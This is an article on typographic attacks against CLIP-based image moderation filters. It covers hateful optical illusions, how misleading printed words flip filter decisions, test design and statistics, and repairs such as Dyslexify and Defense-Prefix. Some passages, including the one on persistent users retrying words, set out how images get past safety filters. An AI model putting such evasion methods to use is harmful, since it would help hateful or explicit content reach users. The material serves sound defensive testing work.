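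In the toy model, this corresponds to a text weight w close to 0. So the encoder barely responds to letters that fill the whole picture, even though it gives a handwritten sticky note more weight than a clock. The researchers suggest that CLIP's training data contained few such illusions, and that web captions usually describe the most obvious content of a picture. An encoder can match those captions without detecting the larger pattern. They add that people can change how they look at a picture, whereas CLIP always produces the same embedding for it.

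However, CLIP's embedding retains some information about the message, though filters such as Q16 weren't trained to use it. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) used the same collection of illusions and trained small networks on top of an unchanged CLIP encoder. With only the original images as input, these networks reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5%. This is the average of the share of hateful images caught and the share of harmless images allowed, so guessing gives 50%.

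#### Blurring the image first

People find these messages by squinting or stepping back, and software can imitate this. Qu and colleagues tried several ways of changing the images before classification, and a Gaussian blur followed by histogram equalisation worked best. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which removes the fine detail of the scene. The equalisation then spreads the remaining brightness values over the full range from black to white, so a faint outline becomes a strong one. With these changes, Q16 flagged 82% of the hateful illusions, up from 21%, and GPT-4o flagged 70%, up from 3%.

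Qu and colleagues did not report false blocks after this change. The 17% for Q16 in the table comes from the original digit illusions. The experiment does not show how many of them Q16 would flag after blurring, or how it would treat ordinary photographs, which make up nearly everything a service receives. A blurred, high-contrast photograph looks quite unlike the images Q16 was trained on, and may look more threatening.

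Chen and Soydaner's results give some reason to worry about false blocks. The filters they tested included a mild blur followed by histogram equalisation. Used without further training, none of their fixed filters exceeded a balanced accuracy of about 60%, because the filters that revealed more hateful messages also caused false alarms. A system with a balanced accuracy of 60% that catches 82% of hateful illusions must also block 62% of harmless ones. The two papers used different classifiers, so this isn't an estimate for Q16, but an operator should measure false blocks before adding a blur to a live filter.

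Shrinking the image has also given mixed results. Li and colleagues reduced their illusions to between 32 and 128 pixels, and all 11 VLMs then identified more than 90% of the hidden words and objects. But when Chen and Soydaner shrank the same images for a smaller VLM, its accuracy fell from 17.0% to 2.7%, perhaps because too little detail remained. Every image in that collection contains something hidden, so neither experiment measures how often a model would wrongly report a word in an ordinary picture.

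#### Training a detector for illusions

Qu and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise hateful illusions. They combined their hateful examples with about 1,500 harmless illusions of digits, objects and ordinary words, and kept a fifth of the images for testing. They compared a linear probe with the soft prompts that Q16 uses, first leaving CLIP's encoder unchanged and then retraining all of it.

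| Method | Encoder | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Unchanged | 0.622 | 0.632 | 0.583 |
| Soft prompts | Unchanged | 0.637 | 0.744 | 0.417 |
| Linear probe | Fully retrained | 0.823 | 0.809 | 0.847 |
| Soft prompts | Fully retrained | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.947 |

This experiment does measure false blocks. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless images, the precision and recall in the last row imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless illusions. But like the blur test, it included no ordinary photographs.

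The 0.938 may also overstate the detector's performance. The collection has only 62 messages and 30 types of scene, and the paper describes a simple division of the images into training and test sets. The same message could appear in both, so the detector may partly have memorised the messages. Qu and colleagues warn that the collection may be too small for training. If an operator retrains the encoder, any other CLIP filters they run would need a second one.

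Chen and Soydaner kept the encoder unchanged and gave it seven versions of each image, including the original, a blurred one and others that emphasise edges or separate light areas from dark. Their system compares these with the same seven versions of every slur and symbol in a library. One small network sets the weight of each version for each image, and another classifies the content as harmful or harmless. The system caught 95.9% of the hateful illusions and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones, raising balanced accuracy to 93.2%. Giving all seven versions equal weight reached 89.1%, so most of the improvement came from using several versions of the image.

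Moderators can add a new symbol to the library without retraining the system, and can see which entry it matched when they review a flag. But the system can only identify messages in the library, and it was less accurate on families of symbols that were not in its training data. It also runs the encoder seven times per image instead of once. Most of the hateful illusions it missed contained symbols, especially faint ones, and in one example it mistook a symbol for a digit.

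## Testing a filter on images with text

Recall measured on a sample of ordinary uploads depends partly on how many of the images contain text. In an invented example, 1,000 of 5,000 violating uploads contain text, and a filter catches 90% of those without text and 60% of those with it. It catches 3,600 of the 4,000 images without text and 600 of the 1,000 with it, so its overall recall is 84%, even though it misses 40% of the violating images with text.

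If memes become popular and 4,000 of the 5,000 violating uploads carry text, the same filter catches 900 and 2,400, and overall recall falls to 66%. Nobody has touched the encoder or the threshold. If q is the share of violating uploads with text, then

overall recall = 0.9 (1 − q) + 0.6q = 0.9 − 0.3q

so every extra 10 percentage points of text cost 3 points of recall. An operator who sees only the overall figure might look for a fault in the software. Sorting the sample with OCR and reporting the two groups separately would show what had happened.

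The gap between the groups still doesn't prove that text causes the misses. Uploads with text include screenshots, posters and cartoons, which may be harder to classify for other reasons. To isolate the effect of the words, the operator has to compare copies of the same picture that differ only in their text.

### Making matched copies

The test should start from the operator's policy. For each category the filter is meant to cover, reviewers collect violating images and acceptable ones, including near misses such as medical photographs under a nudity rule. UnsafeBench can fill gaps, but its categories come from OpenAI's policy. If the violating images all come from the filter's own past flags, recall will look too high, because the sample leaves out the images the filter missed. User reports and random checks of uploads help add some of those missed images. Operators must leave out child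 sexual abuse material, which is generally illegal to hold even for testing.

The reviewers then set aside pictures that already contain text, which are easy to overlook. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet-100, a collection of ordinary object photographs, as the version without added text, but found watermarks and copyright tags in some of the photographs when they inspected them.

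Each remaining picture gets three versions, one with no text, one with neutral text and one with misleading text. Neutral words have nothing to do with the picture or the policy. Misleading words suggest the wrong decision. A violating picture might carry the name of a harmless subject, and an acceptable picture might carry a word that resembles a blocked concept, like "nude" on the lipstick advertisement. The neutral and misleading words should match in length, font, size, colour and position, so that they cover about the same part of the picture.

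The test includes the neutral version because added text both hides part of the picture and carries meaning. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), researchers used an AI image editor to add realistic signs and captions to photographs, which changed 16.3% of the image area on average. Text can greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody chose it to mislead. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) printed random strings on ImageNet photographs, about half of them English words and half meaningless letters, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 33.0%. A tester who used only misleading words would have attributed a drop like that to their meaning.

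In a filter with a fixed threshold, neutral text may also lower the score by taking up part of the embedding, as in the toy model. To separate this from the effect of covering pixels, an operator can test a fourth version of the image with a blank patch where the text would go. The clean photographs in *SCAM* are a similar control, since they show the sticky note without the writing.

Scrambled letters can't replace the blank patch, because CLIP processes them much as it does words. Materzyńska and colleagues showed an encoder images of text, and it picked the matching string from 20,000 candidates 62% of the time for nonsense strings and 76% of the time for real words. Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by how strongly they responded to text, and scrambled letters and real words produced similar rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.98 in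 a small encoder and 0.79 in a larger one.

#### Adding the text

Testers can use software to print words on images, following the method in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023). Azuma and Matsui resize each image, crop it to the 224-by-224-pixel square that CLIP normally receives, and then print a word at a random position where all of it is visible. They use one of three fonts, a size between 20 and 40 points, and one of eight colours, with a thin outline in a different colour to keep the word legible.

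It matters whether the words are added before or after cropping, because cropping might remove a word near the edge before the image reaches the encoder. A test of the whole service, rather than the encoder alone, should add the words to full-size images and send them through the same steps as real uploads, since users will still see any word that the service crops out before classification.

Liu and colleagues also added text without covering any of the picture. They squeezed the picture by a fifth in one direction and printed the word in the strip this freed. The squeeze distorts the picture slightly, so the version without text needs the same squeeze and an empty strip.

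A reviewer should look at every finished version, because the text may have covered what broke the rule or turned a harmless picture into an insult, as with the skunk. If the text has changed the right decision for any version, the reviewer must discard the whole set of copies. Matched copies therefore test only the first kind of failure, in which text outweighs the picture in the filter's decision. Testing for harm carried by the words requires separate images, such as those in ToxicBench or the collection of hateful illusions.

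The operator then fixes the threshold, the encoder version and the list of concepts, and runs all the copies through the filter. A test that adjusted the threshold for each version of an image would measure a filter that can't be deployed, because the operator of a live filter doesn't know which uploads carry misleading text.

### Reading the results

Here are invented results for 400 violating and 2,000 acceptable pictures. A decision flips if adding text to a picture changes what the filter decides.

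| | No text | Neutral text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 80% | 55% |
| Flipped decisions, violating pictures | – | 10% | 34% |
| False-block rate | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| Flipped decisions, acceptable pictures | – | 1.3% | 6.0% |

Misleading text lowers recall by 30 points. Neutral text lowers it by only 5, so the other 25 come from the meaning of the words. If neutral text had caused most of the drop, the operator would have had to look for another cause, perhaps text so large that it covered the evidence, which changing the encoder could not fix.

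The change in the false-block rate understates how many decisions the text changed. Among the acceptable pictures, neutral text lowered the rate by only half a percentage point, or 10 pictures, but it changed 26 decisions. The filter allowed 18 pictures that it had blocked without the text and blocked 8 that it had allowed. Eight users would therefore have had a picture rejected because of an irrelevant caption.

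For the violating pictures, let L be the number that the filter flagged without text but missed with it, G the number that it missed without text but flagged with it, and n the number of pictures. Then

drop in recall = (L − G) / n

share of flipped decisions = (L + G) / n

With misleading text, L is 128 and G is 8. The drop is therefore (128 − 8) / 400, or 30 points, and the share of flips is (128 + 8) / 400, or 34%.

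#### How certain the numbers are

Another 400 pictures would have given a somewhat different drop. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance in the choice of pictures might have moved the result. For matched copies, an approximate interval is

(L − G) / n ± 1.96 × √(L + G − (L − G)² / n) / n

In the example, the square root is √(136 − 36) = 10, so the interval is 30 ± 4.9 points, or roughly 25 to 35. Using a separate set of 400 pictures for each version would have widened it to 30 ± 6.0, because some of the difference could then have come from one set being harder than the other.

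The formula assumes one copy of each kind per picture. If every picture appears with several words, the results for that picture tend to be correlated, and treating them as results from separate pictures makes the interval too narrow. The operator can instead use a bootstrap, which draws pictures at random from the test set with repeats allowed, keeps all the copies of each picture together, and recalculates the drop. After repeating this thousands of times, the operator takes the middle 95% of the recalculated drops as the interval.

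Liu and colleagues used a paired bootstrap with 10,000 draws to measure how much a repair improved several encoders. One encoder's accuracy rose by 11.6 points on a set of 1,000 images (interval 9.3 to 14.0). On a set of 110 images it rose by 6.4 points, but the interval (−2.7 to 15.5) includes zero, so it's unclear from the smaller set whether the repair helped.

Measuring a false-block rate takes a particularly large sample because false blocks are rare. At a rate of 2%, a set of 400 acceptable pictures would contain only about eight, and three more or fewer would change the estimate by more than a third. Operators should also report each policy category separately, since a filter can work well on nudity and badly on hate. Separate reporting produces many comparisons, though, and in 20 comparisons at the 95% level, one on average would show an effect by chance even if there were none. Liu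 and colleagues corrected for this in their 20 comparisons, and only one result, from the set of 110 images, was no longer significant.

These results do not measure how often text misleads the filter in practice. The misleading words were chosen to make the filter fail, while most captions on a service will be closer to neutral or will describe the picture correctly. To measure that rate, the operator still needs a labelled sample of real uploads with text, like the 1,000 in the first example.

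### What the public test sets cover

Researchers who study typographic attacks mostly use the same few collections. Anyone choosing an encoder will come across scores on them.

| Test set | Pictures | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 photographs, 100 categories | 100 different words on coloured tags |
| Disentangling | 180 photographs, 20 objects | 8 different words on sticky notes |
| PAINT | 110 photographs, 89 objects | 87 different words on sticky notes |
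| ImageNet-100-Typo | Photographs from ImageNet-100, 100 categories | A wrong category name, printed by software |

Azuma and Matsui made RTA-100 because they considered the two older photographed sets too small. They wrote the name of one object on a tag, put the tag on a different object (the word "pen" on a frisbee, for example), and photographed it from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. They chose the tag colour, ink colour and one of three lettering styles at random, but took all the pictures with the same model of phone.

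Materzyńska and colleagues built Disentangling to test a way of separating written words from visual concepts in CLIP. Later papers, including the one on RTA-100, list the dataset as having 171 images in 19 categories instead of 180 in 20, so published scores may not all be based on the same images. PAINT is named after a repair method from *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022). The researchers trained that method on photographs of scenes with printed words, then used PAINT's 110 photographs to check whether the improvement carried over to real notes.

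Hufe and colleagues made ImageNet-100-Typo by having software print the name of a wrong category at a random place on each picture, in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial. Software can produce a test set of any size this way, and each altered picture can be compared with its original.

Scores on the same test set may not be comparable if the model chose from different lists of labels. In the original PAINT test, the model chose between two labels, the object and the written word, so guessing would get 50%. Azuma and Matsui let the model choose from the names of all the objects and all the written words. Their unmodified CLIP also scored 50% on PAINT, which is far better than guessing from such a long list. A buyer should ask how many labels the model could choose from.

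Tests on printed and photographed text can also lead to different conclusions. In *SCAM*, printed words were a good substitute for handwriting when the encoders were unmodified. But when Azuma and Matsui compared their repair with PAINT's, PAINT's had the higher average accuracy on printed text (49.9% against 44.2%), while theirs did better on the three photographed sets (64.5% against 55.0%). An operator who tested only on printed text would have chosen the repair that did worse on real tags and notes.

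Like *SCAM*, all four sets only test whether a model can name an everyday object, so they can't be used to estimate a filter's recall on violent or sexual images, or its false-block rate, under a moderation policy. The added word is always a wrong answer, and the sets include no version with a neutral word for comparison. A good score is still a reason to shortlist an encoder, and a sharp drop after a software update is worth investigating.

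### Varied words, fonts and languages

A test that prints the same word on every picture mostly measures the effect of that word. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* tested 579 one-word category names on images that CLIP had classified correctly. Some words caused CLIP to misclassify fewer than 5% of the images as the printed category, while others did so for more than 20%. An operator who tested only a weak word would conclude that the filter was sound. Randomly assigning words from a list of a hundred or more gives a better idea of the usual effect and how much it varies.

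Repeated words also distort measurements that rely on the embeddings, because CLIP gives similar embeddings to unrelated pictures with the same word on them. Liu and colleagues saw this in a score meant to find the attention heads that matter most for typographic attacks. In one encoder, the score's ranking of the heads had a correlation of 0.61 with their measured importance when calculated on clean pictures, but only 0.17 when calculated on pictures carrying words from a list of five.

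Fonts can cause a similar mistake. Hufe and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the pictures in ImageNet-100-Typo from the originals, and it did so perfectly, with an AUC of 1. It had learned what the printed words in that dataset looked like, and many originals that contained real text still counted as free of text. An operator who trained and tested a text detector or a repaired filter on the same style of printing could get a perfect score that is just as useless. The test should include fonts not used in training, some handwriting, and some text that belongs to the scene, such as signs and packaging.

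AI image editors can produce more natural examples. Liu and colleagues used one to add neon signs, speech balloons, street signs, billboards, engraved plates, sculpted letters and watermarks to 5,000 pictures. The editor sometimes misspelt words, so someone has to check the spelling. It may also change other parts of the picture, so that the copies no longer match.

The public test sets use English words. A service whose users write in Arabic, Hindi or Greek needs test words in those languages, chosen by people who speak them, because a translated list will miss locally ambiguous words. An encoder trained on few captions in a script may respond to it less than to English, but this is a guess that needs testing.

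### Keeping the test set separate

Operators often choose a threshold by looking at labelled images. If they use the test images for this, the recall measured on those images gives no independent evidence about new ones. For example, if an operator lowers the threshold until the filter catches 90% of the violating test images, recall on those images will be 90% because the threshold was chosen to produce that result.

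The remedy is to divide the pictures before starting, with one part for choosing the threshold and another for the final measurement. All versions of a picture, with and without text, have to stay in the same part, or the final test won't be independent. Near-duplicates, such as two frames from the same video, should stay together for the same reason. Liu and colleagues divided their edited pictures this way for one of their repairs, choosing its setting on one half and checking the result on the other.

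When a team uses one test set for years, the set gradually becomes more like training data, because the developers keep changing the filter to fix the failures they find. Operators can limit this by withholding some pictures from the developers and adding new ones from recent uploads. Newer encoders may also have been trained on pictures from the public test sets, since anyone can download them.

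### People who adapt

A fixed test measures how a filter copes with the words on its list. Someone who wants to get an image through can try another word after the first one fails. If a randomly chosen word has a chance p of hiding the image, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.3 and five attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. So a filter that resists seven out of ten words in a fixed test may stop fewer than two in ten persistent users. Real attempts aren't independent. Some images are hard to hide with any word, which lowers the figure, but people also learn from their failures, which raises it.

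Security researchers therefore expect a defence to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this is standard practice but didn't test their own repair this way. They argue that it isn't feasible, because the usual methods calculate many tiny changes to the input, and a word can't change by a tiny amount. However, an attacker can also search by trial and error, which doesn't require such calculations. Liu and colleagues state more explicitly what their tests don't cover, including handwriting and heavily distorted or very faint lettering.

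A deployer can partly test a filter's resistance to misleading text with the pictures already collected. The deployer makes ten copies of each violating picture instead of one, adds a different misleading word to each copy, and counts the picture as caught only if the filter flags all ten. The test results should include both this stricter recall and the ordinary recall. A large gap between them means that the filter's success depends on which word a person tries.

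The next step is to have testers try to get pictures past a private copy of the filter, with a fixed number of attempts per picture. The testers should know how the filter works, including any repair, because determined users may eventually work it out. The operator can then report the share of pictures that got through within one, five and twenty attempts. Even if the testers find no failures, the result applies only to those testers, that number of attempts and that version of the filter, so the operator has to repeat the test when the encoder, the threshold or the concept list changes.

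## Making the encoder less sensitive to text

When tests show that words often change a filter's decisions, the operator can try to weaken their effect on the image embedding. Cao and colleagues nearly removed the effect by training a new encoder on images without text, but few operators have the resources to do this. Researchers have therefore developed repairs for existing encoders, which involve retraining part of the model, adding to it, or switching off the parts that process written words.

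### Where CLIP reads

The image encoders in most of this work are vision transformers, the "ViT" in names such as ViT-L/14. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch with a list of numbers, called a token. It adds a class token, which collects information about the whole image. In each of the encoder's layers, attention heads copy information between tokens, and a small network processes each token separately. The encoder computes the image embedding from the class token after the last layer, so a written word can affect the embedding only if attention heads copy information about it to the class token.

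To find out where this happens, Hufe and colleagues trained linear probes on the class token after every layer of five OpenCLIP encoders. They used pictures with a wrong category name printed on them and trained some probes to predict the object and others to predict the printed word.

The probes identified the printed word poorly in the early layers, but their accuracy jumped in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% in all five encoders after the last layer. Accuracy on the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Both kinds of information entered the class token mainly through attention, and the small networks between the attention steps tended to lower the probes' accuracy.

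The 99% result shows that information about the word reaches the end of the encoder, but a probe can pick up information that has no effect on CLIP's answers. The task was also fairly easy, with a hundred possible words in three fonts.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers measured how much of each head's attention goes to text. A head divides the class token's attention among the patches and the class token itself, in shares that add up to 1. The score is

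T = average over images of (attention to patches with text / attention to all patches)

If a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the class token, 0.3 to patches with text and 0.2 to other patches, its score for that image is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. Hufe and colleagues printed words in the bottom two rows of patches on 10,000 photographs and calculated the scores. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, two rows make up a seventh of the image, so a head that spread its attention evenly over the patches would score no more than about 0.14.

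Most heads in the smallest encoder, ViT-B, showed no bias toward the text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The probes' accuracy on the printed word rose quickly only after the layers containing these heads.

This is only a correlation, so the researchers changed the attention directly. In the heads they had selected, they fixed the share of attention that the class token gives to itself and scaled its attention to the patches to make up the rest. The printed words misled the encoder less as this fixed share increased and more as it decreased.

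### Switching off the reading heads

Dyslexify, a fix from Hufe and colleagues, switches off some of these heads without retraining. It sets each selected head's contribution to the class token to zero, but the head still carries information between patches.

A program ranks the heads by attention score and tries switching them off in order, starting with the highest. After switching off a head, it measures accuracy on pictures with misleading words and on the same kind of pictures without them. If accuracy with misleading words hasn't risen, the program switches the head back on and tries the next. If it has risen, the head stays off as long as accuracy without the words is less than one percentage point below the original encoder's. The search ends when a head breaks this limit, or when ten heads in a row fail to raise accuracy with misleading words.

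Here is an invented example.

| Head tried | Accuracy with misleading words | Ordinary accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 80.0% | Starting point |
| A | 58.0% | 79.8% | Stays off |
| B | 57.5% | 79.9% | Back on |
| C | 63.0% | 79.4% | Stays off |
| D | 64.0% | 78.9% | Back on, and the search ends |

The limit applies to the total loss in ordinary accuracy, so head D fails even though D alone lowers it by only half a point. The program never tests the heads after D, even if one of them would have helped without lowering accuracy.

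The search switched off 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in each of the larger encoders. On photographs of real notes and tags, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, 9 to 31 on Disentangling and 15 to 22 on PAINT. The improvement carried over to handwriting even though the search had used only printed words. Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-100 changed by less than a point for every encoder, but ViT-L lost 1.7 points on aircraft models and 1.2 on food, because the search limits accuracy loss only on the kind of pictures it checks. An operator could run the search on their own moderation images instead.

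The search took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L on one H200 graphics processor. The repaired encoder runs as fast as the original.

A simpler method did better than Dyslexify on printed words. Hufe and colleagues used software to find and blur the text in each picture before CLIP processed the picture. With ViT-L, this raised accuracy from 51.9% to 75.1%, compared with 72.2% for Dyslexify. With the larger ViT-G, blurring reached 79.6% and Dyslexify 68.8%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Blurring adds a step for every image, and clean print is probably the easiest text for such software to find. Even so, an operator who can add that step has little reason to prefer Dyslexify on this evidence.

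### Changing the output, the weights or the prompt

Earlier repairs don't require identifying which heads process text. Materzyńska and colleagues (2022) trained a linear projection, a matrix that multiplies CLIP's image and text embeddings to produce new ones. The projection is meant to keep what an image shows and discard the spelling of any words in it.

PAINT, from the same year, retrains the image encoder on pictures with misleading words and then mixes the old and new weights:

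θ = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_retrained

With α = 0 the encoder stays as it was, and with α = 1 the retrained version replaces it. A value in between is meant to keep most of the improvement while losing less of the encoder's general ability.

Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui introduced in 2023, leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. It adds one artificial word before the category name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". Training adjusts only the list of numbers that stands for [DP]. It minimises

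L = L₀ + 3 L₁

where L₀ is the error on pictures with misleading words. L₁ measures how much the prefix changes CLIP's probabilities on the original pictures, which discourages it from altering the meaning of the category names. Without L₁, average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 55.4%, compared with 60.9% with it.

Azuma and Matsui compared the three repairs on OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The first two columns show averages over ten image datasets, and the last shows an average over three sets of photographed tags and notes.

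| Repair | Ordinary pictures | Printed words | Photographed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Learned projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The projection did almost as well as Defense-Prefix on photographed words, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 12 points. On car models, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 40.3%. This is a serious drawback for a filter, because most of the images it receives are ones nobody has tried to disguise. Azuma and Matsui ran all the tests themselves, including those of competing methods, and retrained PAINT with their own settings.

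The prefix also works in systems built on CLIP. When Azuma and Matsui printed words on the objects in a standard detection test, the object detector RegionCLIP scored 25.0, down from 65.5. Adding the prefix to its category names raised the score to 41.0 without changing the detector.

Whether Defense-Prefix is useful for moderation depends on the filter's design. It can't be used with a linear probe, which has no prompts to put a prefix in. Stable Diffusion's checker compares images with embedded phrases, but adding the prefix would require embedding all 17 concepts again and resetting their thresholds.

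The toy model also suggests that the prefix would help with only some of the errors. The prefix changes the concept's embedding, so it could reduce the similarity between the printed word "nude" and a sexual concept, and the lipstick advertisement might pass. But the image embedding stays the same, so an unrelated caption would take up as much of it as before. If so, the prefix would do more to prevent false blocks than to catch explicit photographs with captions.

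Repairs to the image encoder can be used with any filter design, but the operator then has to recompute any stored embeddings, retrain or recheck the classifiers that use them, and set the thresholds again. Even if ordinary accuracy falls by less than a percentage point, the scores may have shifted too much to keep the old thresholds.

#### Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix on the same encoder

Hufe and colleagues trained Defense-Prefix for OpenCLIP's ViT-L and compared it with Dyslexify.

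| Test set | No repair | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.40% | 62.20% | 71.00% |
| Disentangling | 50.56% | 82.78% | 60.56% |
| PAINT | 61.81% | 71.82% | 76.36% |
| ImageNet-100, no added words | 79.76% | 81.70% | 79.52% |

Neither repair is better on every dataset. Dyslexify leads by 88 of 1,000 photographs on RTA-100, while Defense-Prefix leads by 40 of 180 on Disentangling. The difference on PAINT is only five of 110 photographs, which could easily be chance. The paper doesn't explain why the order reverses on Disentangling. That set has only eight different words, so a repair that happens to work on a few of them can gain a lot. Defense-Prefix's improvement on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures probably comes from training on the same collection.

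### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify's search requires a correct label for every picture because it measures accuracy after each change. Two 2026 methods from University of Virginia researchers rank the heads without labels.

They also address a weakness in the attention score. A head can give much of its attention to a patch with text without passing on what the text says. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* therefore takes account of both the attention and the information that the head copies. The method draws thousands of random directions in the space of each head's output. For one direction, let Vⱼ be how strongly the information from patch j points that way, and Aⱼ the attention that the patch receives. The head's output in that direction is F = Σⱼ AⱼVⱼ, and the score of patch j is

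gⱼ = Aⱼ (Vⱼ − F)

A patch's score is positive if giving it more attention would strengthen the head's output in that direction. Suppose the patches with text receive 0.4 of the attention and have V = 2, while the rest of the image has V = 0.5. Then F = 1.1, the text scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the rest of the image scores below zero. The head's output in this direction comes mainly from the text.

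Most random directions have no clear meaning, but averaging over many of them is enough to rank the heads. The method selects the heads whose scores stand out within their layer, then makes the class token attend only to itself in those heads, so that they add nothing from the patches. It needs 1,280 pictures with words added at known positions and took 8 to 46 seconds per encoder.

The table gives averages for five encoders, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. The Dyslexify row uses the figures that Hufe and colleagues published.

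| Repair | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% |

ViT-L/14, the design that Stable Diffusion's checker uses, is an exception to these averages. On this model, Dyslexify scored higher than the random-direction method on both RTA-100 (71.0% against 68.9%) and PAINT (76.4% against 68.9%).

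#### Learning what each head responds to

The other label-free method uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that encodes a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the images that activate it most strongly. In 2025, Joseph and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to steer CLIP by adjusting such features. Liu and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those of Defense-Prefix, but they give no figures and left the method out of their own comparison because its code wasn't available.

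Liu and colleagues train a separate dictionary for each head. For every feature, they collect the images that activate it most and measure how similar those images are to each other in CLIP's space. The images for a Siamese cat feature are similar, while those for a text feature might include a shampoo bottle, a book cover and a street sign, which have little in common except lettering. The average similarity for a head's features is called its Clarity Score, and heads with low scores are therefore likely to process text. Calculating the score requires neither labels nor pictures with added words. The researchers also use a second score that, like the random-direction method, measures how much of a head's output comes from text.

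To test whether the choice of heads matters, they also suppressed the same number of randomly chosen late heads, 20 times for each encoder. On pictures with misleading words, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the encoder. The worst random choice lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 62 points. Suppressing the heads with low Clarity Scores raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 13 to 23 points and never lowered it on ordinary ones by more than 3.3.

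The comparison with older repairs is less reliable. On Disentangling, the published percentages are consistent with a set of 160 photographs for the new method but 180 for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify, so the methods don't seem to have been tested on the same set. RTA-100 probably offers a fairer comparison. On that dataset, the two scores led to average accuracies of 69.9% and 70.8%, compared with Dyslexify's published 68.5%.

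The University of Virginia researchers also ran Dyslexify with less data. For ViT-g/14, it reached 75.6% on Disentangling in one of their papers and 64.4% in the other. Neither paper explains the difference. An operator who uses this kind of search should repeat it with several samples of pictures before trusting the result.

### A switch for each head

Suppressing a head all the time also changes the embeddings of pictures without any text. Liu and colleagues therefore add a switch that suppresses a selected head only when its output is stronger than normal. They first measure the strength of each head's contribution to the class token on pictures without text, and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a new image in which the strength is φ, the rule is

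suppress the head if (φ − μ) / σ > θ

Suppose a head's strength has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and θ is 1. A strength of 2.3 is 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the head stays on. A strength of 2.9 is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the switch suppresses the head for that image. The strength is easy to compute while the encoder runs, so the switch adds very little computation.

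The table compares constant suppression with the switch, again averaged over five encoders.

| How the heads were chosen | Suppression | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Clarity Score | Constant | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Clarity Score | Switched | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| Text score | Constant | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
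| Text score | Switched | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

The switch restored almost all of the accuracy on ordinary pictures that the Clarity Score version had lost, but it lowered accuracy on pictures with misleading words by two to six points. The largest encoder benefited most, and its loss on ordinary pictures shrank from 3.3 points to 0.4. When heads were chosen by the text score, the switch made hardly any difference because constant suppression had reduced accuracy so little.

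The switch may also help a filter by leaving its decisions on some pictures without text unchanged. If every selected head stays on for such a picture, its embedding is the same as before, and so is the filter's decision. How often this happens depends on θ. Liu and colleagues chose θ separately for each encoder and each way of selecting heads, and in four of the ten cases the best value was 0.25. If a head's strength on pictures without text followed a bell curve, it would exceed that level, and the head would switch off, for about 40% of those pictures. An operator who wants to keep existing thresholds may need a higher θ, which gives less protection against misleading words.

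Choosing θ also reintroduces the need for labels. The researchers picked the value that gave the highest accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and they could calculate that accuracy only because they knew what each picture showed.

### Misleading words on skin images

Most of these tests involve everyday objects, but Hufe and colleagues also tested Dyslexify on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L for classifying photographs of skin lesions, including melanoma. They printed misleading diagnoses on the photographs.

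| Image collection | No added words | Misleading words | Misleading words, with Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

The added words lowered accuracy by up to about 22 percentage points, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19.3 points. On photographs without added words, Dyslexify lowered accuracy slightly on ISIC2019 and raised it on the other three collections. The search chose the heads using ISIC2019, so the recovery on the Melanoma collection is better evidence that Dyslexify works on new images.

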